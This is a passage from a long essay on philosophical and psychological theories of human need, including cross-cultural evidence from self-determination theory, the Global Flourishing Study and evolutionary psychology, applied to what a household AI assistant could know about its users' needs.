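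In *A Theory of Human Need* (1991), Len Doyal and Ian Gough set out to list needs that hold in any society. They argued that nobody can participate fully in any form of life without physical health and autonomy, by which they meant the mental competence to deliberate and choose. They used social science to identify intermediate needs that support these two, including clean water, housing, security in childhood, education and "significant primary relationships". Their account of health depends on human biology. Autonomy matters because people are agents, so it would also matter to agents of any other species, but how to protect it in people depends on facts about human beings.

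People meet these needs differently from place to place. Theorists call the particular good or practice that meets a need its *satisfier*. Pölzler gives the example of Austrians eating schnitzel and South Koreans eating bulgogi, which are different satisfiers of the same need for food.

David Miller thinks some needs depend on social norms, because people suffer harm when they can't live a minimally decent life in their own society. People need food everywhere, and in any technologically advanced society they also need literacy. This explains, as human nature could not, why a child today should learn to read although most people in history never did.

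The economist Amartya Sen preferred to talk about *capabilities*, meaning real options to do or be something, such as being well nourished. People who have the option to eat well are still free to fast. But some options, such as buying a sports car, hardly matter, so we need a way to choose the important ones. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum chose ten. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) explains that she looks for freedoms so central that a life without them would not be worthy of human dignity. This is a moral standard for human lives, which biologists could not discover.

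Fardell (2022), in *Well-Being as Need Satisfaction*, moves furthest from human nature as a standard by defending categorical needs that may belong to only one person. These needs come from commitments central to someone's life, such as a vocation or a relationship. Frankfurt would object that a need based on what someone has chosen to pursue is just "his own concoction". Fardell replies that people can't just decide to drop their real commitments. If so, a nun may *need* her religious life, even if few people share that need.

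None of these accounts bases a need's importance on its being part of human nature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Soran Reader explicitly held that needs rooted in our common nature have no special moral standing, although she thought governments may sensibly concentrate on the needs that most people share. This seems right, because someone with a rare disease needs his medicine as much as other people need food.

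### Does the widower need company?

Human and Watkins (2022), in *Needs and Artificial Intelligence*, want designers to build AI around needs rather than wants, though they admit that researchers have no agreed definition of a need. They treat "meeting friends" as a satisfier, a way to meet a need, just as eating carrots is a way to meet the need for nutrition. On that view, the widower may only need to avoid loneliness, and talking to a machine might be his way to do that. But if he needs *human* company, the machine may ease his loneliness without meeting that need, much as chewing gum dulls hunger without providing nutrition.

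The theories handle his case differently:

- **Wiggins:** The widower needs human company only if he can't realistically avoid harm without it. Because this depends on the available technology, a good enough machine could abolish the need.
- **Colton:** We should compare how his life would go with more human company and without it. He might need some visits even if they only partly relieved his loneliness.
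- **Frankfurt:** His need matters if he would suffer without people whatever he decided to want.
- **Braybrooke:** Companionship is on the list, but he could run his household and vote without seeing his neighbours, so it is unclear how much he needs.
- **Doyal and Gough:** He needs relationships that support his health and autonomy. A machine that kept him cheerful could still fail him if he came to rely on it for every decision.
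- **Miller:** It depends on whether a life with only a machine to talk to counts as decent in his society. It probably doesn't at present, but that could change.
- **Nussbaum and Sen:** He should have a real option of company. Having neighbours next door isn't enough if he has lost the confidence to knock.

For most of these theories, the central question is an empirical one about what a machine can do for him. The fact that humans are a sociable species is some evidence that he will suffer without people, but evidence about him in particular would be better.

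The widower may be missing something even if he stays healthy and content, because a machine can't choose to be his friend. But this would mean that friendship is good in itself, as Finnis thinks. We would then be relying on a theory of what makes a life good, not on the idea of need alone.

Even if he does need people, it isn't obvious who should keep him company. Kimberley Brownlee argues that where nobody has a special responsibility for someone deprived of company, there is a general duty to associate with him. Others think only people who already have a connection with him have this duty. On either view the duty falls on people, so the assistant might be most useful by helping a neighbour to visit.

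### Objections to needs

One objection is that people's lists of needs vary too much. A Bedouin may claim to need camels, and a New Yorker may claim to need good internet access. Much of this disagreement is about satisfiers, since both people need some way to travel and communicate. But the philosopher Kate Soper argues in *A Theory of Human Need*, her review of Doyal and Gough, that the more abstract a list is, the less it offends relativists and the less it helps anyone make policy. Few people would object to "significant primary relationships", but the phrase doesn't settle how many visitors the autistic adult should have.

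Another objection is that there is no sharp line between needs and wants. Refrigerators, central heating and the internet were once luxuries, and many people now call them needs. A sceptic could say that a need is just a want that society has come to expect people to satisfy. Miller's theory offers a reason to count the internet as a need, because someone who can't get online may be unable to apply for a job or see a doctor. This reasoning is less convincing for television, which people may simply have got used to having.

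Ordinary speakers don't draw the line where most theorists do. Pölzler, Tomabechi and Hannikainen (2023), in *Broad, subjective, relative*, gave 149 people in Britain and the United States hypothetical cases in which a supposed basic need lacked some feature that philosophers consider important. Participants were divided on whether someone could have a basic need for a thing when lacking it did her no serious harm. On average, they denied that everyone must share a basic need, even within one culture, and leaned towards the view that a basic need must help a person flourish. But they agreed that people can be wrong about their basic needs and that such needs are not just preferences. This supports the distinction between needs and wants, but it also suggests that customers may expect an assistant that promises to meet their "basic needs" to do much more than keep them from harm.

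The most serious worry for an assistant is paternalism. James Griffin imagined a group of scholars who prefer a library extension to exercise equipment. The equipment would serve their health, which is a need, while the library would serve aims specific to scholars. Griffin thought it would be odd to be obliged to give them the equipment instead.

Defenders of needs reply that people can help decide what they need and how to meet it. Pölzler adds that autonomy may itself be a need, and that governments only have to *enable* people to meet their needs, which leaves people free to fast or never open a book. These are good safeguards, but they don't fully answer Griffin, whose scholars understand their choice and have already made it. His example seems to show that needs shouldn't always come before wants, even when both belong to the same person.

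This does not mean we should defer to every choice. If a village gets clean water for the first time, there is no reason to keep the polluted well open just to give people a choice. The widower may also be less like the scholars than he appears, because his assistant may have helped form his preference.

Finally, some needs have no clear upper limit. Doctors can nearly always do more to prolong a life, and a government that put needs strictly first might spend its whole budget on a few patients with rare conditions. Pölzler answers that needs can have priority without having absolute priority, so at some point the money may do more good elsewhere. The same reply applies to an assistant that could always find one more health check to suggest, though somebody still has to decide when it should stop.

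### What a needs theory leaves open

Even a complete list of needs would give an assistant little guidance for much of its daily work. Suppose someone is healthy, safe, well rested and not lonely, and asks for help choosing between learning the cello and planting a garden. Neither choice would harm her. Laukkonen and colleagues describe the same problem in AI safety, where a system trained only to avoid bad outcomes has a large range of "not-unsafe" behaviour and nothing positive to aim for. A defender of needs could raise the threshold from avoiding harm to flourishing, which the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe connected with needs. But then we would have to say what flourishing is, and the natural law theorists disagreed about that.

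A list of needs also doesn't settle what to do when they can't all be met. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers two people whose daily food falls short by 1,000 and 500 kilocalories, when there are only 600 more to share. Dividing the food in proportion to their needs gives them 400 and 200, which leaves the hungrier person 600 short and the other 300. Giving them 550 and 50 instead would leave both 450 short. That seems fairer here, but in medicine the same rule might mean devoting everything to patients whom treatment can barely help. A compromise is to give extra weight to those in greater need, but then curing enough minor headaches could outweigh one person's kidney transplant.

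One person's needs can also conflict. If the teenager is still revising at midnight for a morning exam, she needs sleep for her health, but she also needs an education. Doyal and Gough's theory includes both needs. An assistant would have to know how tired she is, how much the exam matters and what she thinks about it before it could sensibly suggest that she go to bed.

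## Whether people everywhere have the same needs

Doyal and Gough derived their list of needs mainly by argument, but psychologists have tried to find universal needs by measurement. If they have succeeded, a company that sells its assistant in Peru, China and Belgium could use one list for all its customers, and the knowledge premise would be well supported.

Something people almost everywhere like, such as sweet food, may still be only a want. To establish that something is a need, researchers have to show that going without it harms people in every kind of society, including people who don't value it. Vitamin C clearly meets this test, since sailors who lacked it were getting scurvy centuries before anyone knew that vitamins existed.

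Psychological needs are harder to test, and some psychologists think that people learn them. On this view, a society that prizes independence teaches its members to want it, and only those who have learned the lesson suffer without it. A simple equation shows how the two views differ:

well-being = *a* + *bS* + *cV* + *d*(*S* × *V*)

Here *S* is how fully a person's need is satisfied and *V* is how much they value satisfying it. If people learn their needs, *d* should be large, because satisfaction mostly helps those who value it. If the need is like vitamin C, *b* should be positive and *d* close to zero, because satisfaction helps people about equally however much they value it.

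### Maslow's hierarchy

The best-known list of needs comes from the American psychologist Abraham Maslow, who in 1943 put them in order: bodily needs such as food, then safety, love and belonging, esteem, and finally self-actualisation, or becoming everything one can be. He thought that a need has little influence on people until they have largely met the ones before it, though he allowed for exceptions such as martyrs. He had little evidence for this. Baumeister and Leary (1995), in *The Need to Belong*, point out that when Maslow restated his claim about belonging in 1968, he presented no new data and didn't review anyone else's.

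Louis Tay and Ed Diener published a much larger test in 2011. They used Gallup World Poll data from about 60,000 people in 123 countries. The poll had asked about food, shelter, money, safety, support and respect. Tay and Diener compared how fully people had met six needs with how they rated their lives and with their recent good and bad feelings.

Meeting needs such as food, safety, friendship and respect was associated with higher well-being in every region of the world. People tended to secure food and safety first, as Maslow would have expected, but how much they benefited from friends or respect depended very little on whether they had done so. Company may still help a widower who is behind on his rent, and an assistant that strictly followed Maslow's order would needlessly put off helping him find it until the rent was paid.

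Tay and Diener also found that food and shelter had the strongest link with people's ratings of their lives, while support and respect had the strongest link with good feelings. Which need looks most important therefore depends partly on what researchers ask. People rated their lives by placing them on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best. *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder*, a later analysis of data from 22 countries, suggests that this rating is not the best summary of how well someone is doing.

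### The need to belong

Baumeister and Leary closely examined one of the needs on lists like Maslow's. They proposed that people need frequent, pleasant contact with a few others, within lasting relationships in which each cares about the other's welfare. Chatting with a series of strangers would not meet this need, nor would having a caring brother with whom one never talks.

"The Need to Belong" (Baumeister and Leary, 1995) sets nine tests for calling a motive fundamental. The motive should operate in almost any circumstances, apply to everyone and not derive from some other motive. It should affect people's feelings, direct their thoughts and make them act to satisfy it. It should also influence many kinds of behaviour and help to explain patterns that historians and economists study. Finally, to count as a need rather than a want, it must do more than upset people for a while when it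 goes unmet. If belonging is a need, people who lack relationships should have worse health or more trouble coping.

"The Need to Belong" reviews the existing research and concludes that belonging is a fundamental human need. People form bonds easily and resist breaking them, and those without close relationships do worse in many ways. Much of this evidence is correlational, so part of the link may be illness causing loneliness. The theory also makes the less obvious predictions that people should stop looking for company once they have enough, and that a new friend should in time be able to replace an old one. The first prediction is useful for understanding the autistic adult, who may simply need less company than most people to have enough.

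Baumeister and Leary say their theory that people need to belong would fail if many people could live happy and healthy lives in isolation. That is a fair test, and a few contented hermits would not be enough to refute the theory. But they also say that no culture could eradicate the need, except perhaps in "an occasional, seriously warped individual". In *The Relentless Pursuit of Acceptance and Belonging* (2022), Leary and Gabriel likewise cite evidence that the desire appears in all *normal* people in all cultures. If people are classed as abnormal because they are happy alone, they can't count as evidence against the theory.

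The widower's assistant meets one part of the definition, because it gives him frequent and pleasant contact, perhaps more than his neighbours ever did. It meets the other part only if a machine can care about his welfare and he can care about its.

### Autonomy, competence and relatedness

Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, has produced most of the direct tests of whether people everywhere have the same needs. Vansteenkiste, Ryan and Soenens (2020) trace its current list of needs to a 2000 paper by Deci and Ryan. *Relatedness* is feeling close to other people, *competence* is feeling able to do what one sets out to do, and *autonomy* is feeling that one acts willingly. The theory also distinguishes a need that is merely unmet, as when a person has few friends, from one that someone or something frustrates, as when the people a person wanted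 as friends shut them out.

Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2014), in *Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures*, tested whether satisfying these needs helps people who don't value them. They first asked about 680 adolescents in Belgium and China how well each need was met and how important it was to them. Autonomy and competence each predicted well-being, with standardised effects of 0.36 and 0.41, so a student who scored one standard deviation higher on autonomy scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on well-being, if the other needs were equal. Relatedness added almost nothing (0.04) once the other two were taken into account. The effect of valuing a need, *d* in the equation above, was between −0.02 and 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero.

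They then surveyed 1,051 university students in the United States, China, Belgium and Peru. They used half of the sample to build a better questionnaire and the other half to test the theory, with these results:

| Need | Satisfaction and life satisfaction | Satisfaction and vitality | Frustration and depressive symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Relatedness | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
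| Competence | no clear link | 0.42 | 0.17 |

These effects are again standardised, and they held after allowing for income, health and satisfaction with money. A model with the same effects in all four countries fitted the data about as well as one that let them differ. This time the researchers asked how much students *desired* more of each need, and the strength of that desire again made no clear difference.

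This is good evidence that the needs matter in all four places, but weaker evidence about people who don't value them, because the first study had so few. On a scale from 1 to 5, the Belgian students rated the importance of relatedness at 4.68 on average, and the Chinese students rated it at 4.40. The second study had more variety, but it asked students how much they would like certain *changes* in their lives, and someone with plenty of friends could truthfully say she didn't want more. The final analysis also included fewer than 150 students from each country, so it could have missed a modest difference between countries.

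Other research comes closer to the test that vitamin C passes. Chen and colleagues mention a study which found that people who say close relationships are unimportant to them still benefit from feeling connected. They also discuss experiments that measured people's motives without asking about them. People with weak motives for achievement or company still gained when they felt competent or connected, but they gained less than others in particular activities, such as a sports course. So *d* may be small rather than zero, and an assistant shouldn't take "I don't need anyone" as proof that the speaker needs no one, or assume that the speaker needs as much company as everyone else.

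The questionnaires also overlap with what they are meant to predict. One item about frustrated competence is "I feel like a failure because of the mistakes I make". A depressed student is likely to agree with this *because* she is depressed. Following people over time helps, and Chen and colleagues cite a study in which frustrated needs predicted a rise in bulimic symptoms over six months. But they surveyed their own participants only once, so they draw no conclusions about causes.

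### Is autonomy a Western ideal?

Of the three needs, critics most often call autonomy Western. In a 1999 experiment, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper gave puzzles to children in San Francisco. White American children did best when they chose the puzzles themselves, while Asian American children did best when they believed their mothers had chosen them. Other researchers found that people's satisfaction with themselves and their freedom was more closely tied to life satisfaction in individualist countries than elsewhere.

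Defenders of the theory reply that their critics have confused acting willingly with acting independently. The nun has promised to obey her superiors, so she is not independent, but she can be autonomous in Deci and Ryan's sense because she wants to live that way. A young man whose parents throw him out is independent against his will. The children who worked hard at their mothers' puzzles may have been glad to follow their mothers' choice. Chen and colleagues report that researchers studying adolescents in Belgium, China and Greece could distinguish the two, and that willingness was more closely related to well-being than independence was.

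The evidence since then mostly favours the defenders. A 2018 meta-analysis by Shi Yu and colleagues pooled studies from the United States and East Asia and found a correlation of a little under 0.5 between autonomy and well-being, with no clear difference between the regions. *The Contribution of Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction to Psychological Well-Being* compares older people in China and France, a useful addition to research on students. Autonomy and relatedness each had much the same link with well-being in both countries. The link differed for competence, which hardly anyone calls a Western need.

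But the reply succeeds by making autonomy a less demanding idea. It is no surprise that people everywhere dislike feeling forced. Many Western admirers of autonomy mean something more demanding, such as questioning their parents' beliefs and planning their own lives, and the data give no reason to think that everyone needs that. The less demanding idea also doesn't exclude the influence that worried critics of preferences. If the widower gladly lets his assistant make all his decisions, he counts as autonomous, even if months of flattery made him glad to.

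### Does the questionnaire mean the same thing everywhere?

Comparisons between countries work only if the questions measure the same thing in each, which researchers call measurement invariance. They usually assume that a person's answer to each item depends on the underlying need like this:

answer = τ + λ × (how far the need is met) + error

λ is how strongly answers to the item depend on the need, and τ is the expected answer when the score on the need is zero. If λ is the same in two countries, researchers can compare how strongly the need is related to well-being in each. They can compare *average* levels of the need only if τ is also the same. Having the same λ but different τ is like measuring temperature in Celsius in one country and Kelvin in the other. A rise of five degrees is the same on both scales, but a reading of 20 is a different temperature on each because their zeros differ.

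Chen and colleagues tested whether λ was the same. The American students in their sample reported greater need satisfaction, energy and life satisfaction than the Chinese students, but also more depressive symptoms. They may have been both happier and more depressed, but it is at least as likely that students in the two countries use the ends of a scale differently or compare themselves with different people.

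The researchers dropped four items that failed the test for λ. Two of them, "I feel free to do things my own way" and one about having a real say, failed in China, where the wording may have suggested independence. Dropping them was correct if the aim was to measure willingness. But a critic could fairly say that cultures disagree about autonomy exactly where these items failed, and that a scale without them will overstate their agreement.

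The remaining scale has worked fairly well across countries and languages. In *Basic psychological needs satisfaction*, Grubbs, Tóth-Király and colleagues (2025) tested it with 76,597 people in 32 countries and 22 languages and found "partial-to-strong" invariance. The participants came from an international survey about sex, so they may not be typical of their countries.

### Who takes part

Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan argued in *The Weirdest People in the World?* (2010) that psychologists know far less about people in general than they suppose. Most of their samples come from societies that are Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic ("WEIRD"). One survey of leading journals found that 96% of participants came from countries with 12% of the world's population. People from WEIRD societies are often unusual, even in how they see. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines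 look unequal because of the arrowheads on their ends. American students see a large difference between the lines, while San foragers of the Kalahari see hardly any.

The criticism doesn't show that needs vary, because a narrow sample can still give the right answer, but it does mean that researchers have to check. Adding students from Beijing and Lima is only part of that check, because they live in big cities, and most of the Peruvian students and about half of the Chinese ones had a parent who had been to university. Chen and colleagues call for studies of poorer and less educated people.

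The Global Flourishing Study follows nationally representative samples over several years. VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025) report its first results, from 202,898 people in 22 countries, in *The Global Flourishing Study*. Participants answered twelve questions, each on a scale from 0 to 10, about happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and money. They also described their childhoods.

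People who had felt like outsiders as children scored 0.26 points lower on average than those who had not, after adjusting for the other childhood experiences they reported. Those who remembered abuse scored 0.34 points lower. These differences are modest, since the standard deviation within a country is between 1.3 and 2 points, but the gap for feeling like an outsider was about as large as the gap for growing up in a family that found it very difficult to get by (0.27). Both experiences were linked to lower scores in every country with data. This consistency fits the idea of a need to belong better than the idea that only some cultures teach people to mind exclusion.

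By contrast, married people scored higher than single people in most countries but 0.39 points lower in India and 0.35 lower in Tanzania. If people everywhere need close relationships, marriage seems to be one way to meet that need, and to work better in some places than in others. That need would not justify an assistant in trying to find the nun a husband.

A link that appears everywhere is not enough to show a need either. In all 22 countries, people who went to religious services more than once a week scored higher than those who never went. The gap ranged from 2.33 points in Hong Kong to 0.15 in India, where it may be due to chance. Few people would conclude that everyone needs to attend services. Perhaps worshippers get company or a sense of purpose that others find elsewhere, or people whose lives are going well are more likely to attend.

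Another difficulty is that unhappy adults may remember their childhoods as unhappier than they were. The researchers calculated that, to explain away the link with abuse, a hidden factor would have to be associated with both abuse and lower flourishing by a ratio of about 1.7, beyond everything they had measured. That is reassuring but not conclusive, since a gloomy temperament might be associated that strongly with both.

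*Cohort update* (Padgett, Cowden and colleagues, 2026) describes the study's second round, which added mainland China and kept 62% of the original participants. Retention was 84% in the United States but under 24% in Hong Kong, and the results could mislead if lonely people are more likely to drop out. But researchers now also ask participants how much they *value* the various parts of flourishing. They could use the answers to test whether exclusion harms people who say they don't care about relationships, in samples much more representative of the whole population than any group of students.

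### Where the baby sleeps

Even if everyone has the same need, people may meet it in ways that look like neglect to each other. In 1992 Gilda Morelli, Barbara Rogoff and colleagues published interviews with Maya mothers in Guatemala and middle-class parents in the United States about where their babies slept. All the Maya mothers slept with their babies, while none of the American parents regularly slept with their newborns. Many of the Americans explained that they wanted the child to become independent. The Maya mothers were shocked to hear that American babies often slept in another room, and felt sorry for the babies.

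Both groups were trying to give a baby rest, safety and caring parents, but one did it by keeping the baby close and the other by teaching it to settle alone. If a new parent asks the assistant where the baby should sleep, "infants need security" wouldn't help, since both groups would agree with it. Evidence about harm is more useful. For instance, sharing a bed is considerably more dangerous if a parent smokes or has been drinking, and the assistant should mention this in either country. Among safe arrangements, the parents' own customs and plans seem a better guide than anything the two groups have in common.

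### How general the shared needs are

The data support a short list of very general needs. Wherever researchers have looked with reasonable care, people who feel excluded, forced or incapable tend to be worse off, and this seems to depend little on whether they say they value belonging, choice or competence. A thorough relativist would expect less agreement than this. But nobody has found an order in which people everywhere must meet these needs, or an amount of company that is enough for everyone. Findings about something as specific as marriage can reverse from one country to another.

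These results are also averages. Every country would show an average effect of 0.4 if everyone gained 0.4 from having a need met, but also if four people in five gained 0.5 and the fifth gained nothing. Chen and her co-authors could rule out large differences between their four countries more easily than differences between two people on the same street. So a company could reasonably have its assistant look out for loneliness in both Lima and Ghent, but it could not infer from either city's average that a particular customer was lonely.

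## Evolutionary psychology as a source for the list

Surveys can show that people in both Lima and Ghent do badly when they feel excluded, but not why. Evolutionary psychologists try to explain such patterns by asking what problems our ancestors had to solve to survive and have children. If they succeed, the company selling the household assistant could use their results to extend its short list of needs and separate what belongs to human nature from what is merely common. Several writers on AI have turned to this science, or to the related study of emotion in animals, to find out what people value.

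### From ancestral problems to predictions

An adaptation is a trait that exists because it helped ancestors survive and reproduce. Evolutionary psychologists look for adaptations in the mind, usually in three steps. Research on cheating is a well-known example:

1. *Describe a problem that ancestors faced.* People who exchanged favours could lose out to those who took a favour and gave nothing back.
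2. *Predict a trait that would have helped.* People should be good at noticing when someone takes a benefit without meeting its conditions, even if they are poor at similar reasoning about other things.
3. *Look for the trait in people today.*

In the 1980s the psychologist Leda Cosmides carried out the third step with a puzzle that Peter Wason had invented. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to check that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is E and 7, but usually no more than about a quarter of people get it right. Cosmides then gave students a rule of the same form from an imaginary culture in which eating cassava root is a privilege of married men. The rule was that a man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on his face. About three-quarters of the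 students correctly checked the man eating cassava and the man without a tattoo. They had never heard of the rule, so familiarity doesn't explain their success.

Some traits are by-products, which accompany an adaptation without having been useful themselves. Bones are white because of the minerals that make them strong, but their whiteness never helped anyone. By-products are often hard to tell apart from adaptations. Some researchers think that music evolved because it bound groups together, while the psychologist Steven Pinker has suggested that it merely gives pleasure by stimulating abilities that evolved for other purposes, such as language.

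An adaptation can also work badly because the environment has changed since it evolved, which evolutionary psychologists call mismatch. A taste for sugar once led people to ripe fruit and honey, and now it leads teenagers to sweet shops. *Evolutionary Psychology*, a reference page on the LessWrong forum, describes a man in a bar who is attracted to a woman's clear complexion. Clear skin was once a sign of fertility, but hers comes from make-up, and he uses a condom because he doesn't want children. His attraction evolved because it led to children, so an AI that served that evolutionary purpose would be working against what he wants.

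### Starting from what mammals share

Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, propose using biology only as a starting point for AI systems that learn human values. They divide these values into three parts: values that people share with other mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. They expect AI systems to learn human values by watching what people do, but a system has to begin with rough assumptions about what it will find. They would take these assumptions from the work of the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who described seven emotional systems in the brains of all mammals: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic/grief (the distress of a young animal separated from its mother, for example) and play.

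Sarma and Hay imagine a household robot that works out that the family pet is nutritious but doesn't understand what the animal means to the family. Better starting assumptions could prevent a nasty dinner. Suppose the robot begins by thinking it equally likely that the family keeps its cat for company or for food. It then sees people stroking the cat, and each sighting is three times as likely if the cat is there for company. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of company after *n* independent sightings are:

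odds = starting odds × 3ⁿ

The robot needs five sightings to be at least 99% sure that the cat is not food. If it knows that mammals tend to care for those they live with, and so starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the cat is company, it needs only three. But if a mistaken theory made it start with odds of 9 to 1 that the cat is food, it would need seven.

A bad starting assumption can therefore be worse than none, and many findings in psychology have turned out to be unreliable. When a large group of researchers repeated 100 published psychology experiments in 2015, only 36% gave statistically significant results, compared with 97% of the originals. In *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017) accept that this affects their proposal. They want researchers to identify the "linchpin" findings that the study of human values depends on, and to replicate those before anyone builds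 an AI on them. When they published *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (Sarma, Safron and Hay, 2018), they had already started a project to collect suggestions for studies to check. They also offered a second way of dividing up human values, which gives storytelling, gift-giving and membership of families and groups a category of their own. They present both divisions as informal, and neither is a finding yet.

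Panksepp's seven systems are also in dispute. His best evidence came from experiments on animals. Electrical stimulation of particular deep brain areas produces organised behaviour such as attack or flight, and animals will work to switch some kinds of stimulation on and others off. Rats still play after surgeons remove the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which is especially large in humans. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett accepts that there are circuits for behaviours like freezing and fleeing, but doubts that these are circuits for emotions like fear. A frightened rat may freeze, run or attack, depending on where it is, and people can be afraid without doing any of these. She thinks the brain constructs emotions from more general ingredients, including concepts that people learn from their culture. Sarma and colleagues list this disagreement among the controversies that need settling.

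Both sides may be partly right, since rats and people could share a circuit for crying out when alone without sharing everything that a widower means by grief. That would be enough for a robot's starting assumptions, but it wouldn't make Panksepp's systems a list of what to provide. The list includes both rage and care, with no reason for the assistant to encourage one more than the other. Even an important system can be a poor target. Panksepp found that small doses of opiates reduce the cries of puppies separated from their mothers, even though the puppies are still separated.

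Sarma and Hay don't claim that mammalian values make up all human values. They expect the system to correct its assumptions as it learns from people's behaviour, so it would eventually follow what it had learned. This makes their proposal easier to defend, but it brings back the problem of whose behaviour the system should learn from.

### Human values defined as adaptations

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (Dearnaley, 2025) gives evolution a much larger role. In this LessWrong post, Roger Dearnaley proposes an alternative to CEV, which he finds too loosely defined to rely on. He imagines an AI built to learn human values, which he defines as people's evolved adaptations about which outcomes they prefer. Some of these serve a person and their relatives, like wanting all the money in every bank in town. Others are compromises that allow people to live together, like accepting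 that nearly all of that money belongs to someone else. He also includes simple tastes, such as liking flowers and temperatures of around 75°F.

Dearnaley avoids Hume's objection by claiming only to describe what people value and offering the rest as practical advice to people who want an AI that serves them. In *Constitutional AI Alignment* (Dearnaley, 2026), he argues that AI should serve the desires that evolution gave people, whether or not those desires still increase their fitness. He had earlier written, in *2.5. Evolution and Ethics* (Dearnaley, 2024), that the purpose of a well-designed artificial agent is to maximise its creators' evolutionary fitness, which is close to saying that AI should help people have as many descendants as possible. *Constitutional AI Alignment* rejects that goal because an AI pursuing it might turn people into bacteria, which could live in far greater numbers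 on the same resources.

But if our actual desires are what matter, it is hard to see why they must be adaptations. If Pinker is right that the love of music is a by-product, Dearnaley's definition, taken literally, would leave music out of human values, or include it only indirectly, as something that gives pleasure by engaging abilities we have for other reasons. This debate doesn't matter to a customer who asks the assistant to play Schubert, and it would be strange if it mattered to how the assistant responds.

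Dearnaley is careful to say that evolved values rank outcomes only partly. In a complete ranking, any two outcomes can be compared, so that one is better or they are equally good. A partial ranking leaves some pairs unranked. Suppose a woman asks the assistant to help her choose between jobs, and that human nature favours both living near one's family and doing work that feels worthwhile. She has four possibilities:

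- *A:* near her parents, in a job she finds worthwhile
- *B:* near her parents, in a job she finds pointless
- *C:* far from her parents, in a job she finds worthwhile
- *D:* far from her parents, in a job she finds pointless

*A* is the best of the four options, and *D* is the worst. But *B* is better than *C* in one way and worse in another, so human nature doesn't rank those two unless it also fixes how much each good matters. If it doesn't, an assistant could order the four *A, B, C, D* or *A, C, B, D*, and both orders would fit human nature equally well. With ten options that human nature doesn't rank against each other, there are 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders.

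Dearnaley sees this as leaving designers with many good choices, and for some purposes he is right. A partial ranking is enough to show that an AI should not kill all the humans, which is his own example of a clear answer. It is less useful for a household assistant, because nobody needs help choosing between *A* and *D*, and people are most likely to ask for advice about *B* and *C*. Dearnaley suggests that some evolved values may be conditional, so that people who grow up in a society in danger care more about keeping the group together and less about individual freedom. If researchers could establish such conditions, they might be able to rank more pairs, but they would need much more detailed knowledge than evolutionary psychologists now have.

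Dearnaley admits this too. He says that much of the field consists of plausible "just-so" hypotheses, and that AIs would have to more or less complete the science before they could finish learning our values. A company today therefore can't get a list from his proposal, though a future AI could use it to decide where to look.

### What the evidence supports

Some of the field's findings are fairly solid. In 1989 the psychologist David Buss published a survey of what 10,047 people wanted in a partner, with 37 samples from 33 countries. He reasoned that pregnancy and nursing made resources especially important to ancestral women, while ancestral men gained from choosing fertile partners, and fertility in women is linked to youth and health. He therefore predicted several differences between the sexes:

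| Prediction | Samples with a clear difference in the predicted direction |
|---|---|
| Women care more about a partner's financial prospects | 36 of 37 |
| Men care more about a partner's looks | 34 of 37 |
| Men prefer partners younger than themselves | 37 of 37 |
| Men care more about a partner's chastity | 23 of 37 |

The result for chastity is a reason for caution, because people of both sexes in China considered it very important, while Swedes hardly cared about it. In a further analysis of the survey, Buss and his colleagues found that nationality explained about 14% of the variation in answers on average, and sex only about 2%. Men and women both rated love and a dependable character as most important, above money and looks.

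In 2020 Kathryn Walter and colleagues repeated the main tests with 14,399 people in 45 countries. Women again cared more about financial prospects, and men about looks and youth. The psychologists Alice Eagly and Wendy Wood had argued that such differences come from social roles, and that women look for money in a husband where they have little chance of earning it themselves. Walter and colleagues found that couples were closer in age in countries with more equality between the sexes, as their theory predicts, but equality did not reliably predict the differences in what men and women wanted. This favours the evolutionary explanation, though no country has full equality yet, and surveys like these reach educated city-dwellers more easily than poor farmers.

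Still, an assistant could do little with the result. The difference between men and women over financial prospects was roughly 0.3 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman would care more about a partner's financial prospects than a randomly chosen man about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the sexes did not differ. If the widower wanted help finding a new partner, the assistant would learn far more by asking him what he was looking for.

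Research on morality has produced more useful agreement. The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and his colleagues argue that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, and they derive seven rules from this idea: help your family, help your group, return favours, be brave, defer to superiors, divide disputed resources fairly, and respect other people's property. In a 2019 study of ethnographic records from 60 societies, they found 962 judgements of these kinds of behaviour, of which 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people could admire someone who stole openly because it showed he wasn't afraid of anyone. In 2024 Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry used software to search records from another 196 societies, and again found most of the seven rules in most societies.

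This is good evidence that people everywhere approve of cooperating, but the researchers were looking for seven values they had chosen, so they could have missed others. The agreement is also fairly limited, since people who all approve of deferring to superiors may disagree about who the superiors are and when to disobey them. And a society's approval of something is weak evidence that a person needs it. An assistant that tried to provide all seven would encourage the teenager to be deferential, which might benefit her parents more than her.

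Other findings have not replicated. For years, evolutionary psychologists reported that women prefer more masculine men on the most fertile days of the menstrual cycle. They reasoned that masculine men offered good genes while gentler men made better fathers, so women gained by preferring masculine men when they were likely to conceive. Many of the studies were small and estimated fertility by counting days. In 2018 Benedict Jones and colleagues published a much larger study of 584 women. They measured the women's hormones repeatedly and found no convincing evidence that preferences for masculine faces changed with hormone levels. The original explanation had sounded about as plausible as the one Buss gave for his predictions, so a company can't judge these claims by how much sense they make.

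### Can anyone show that a trait is an adaptation?

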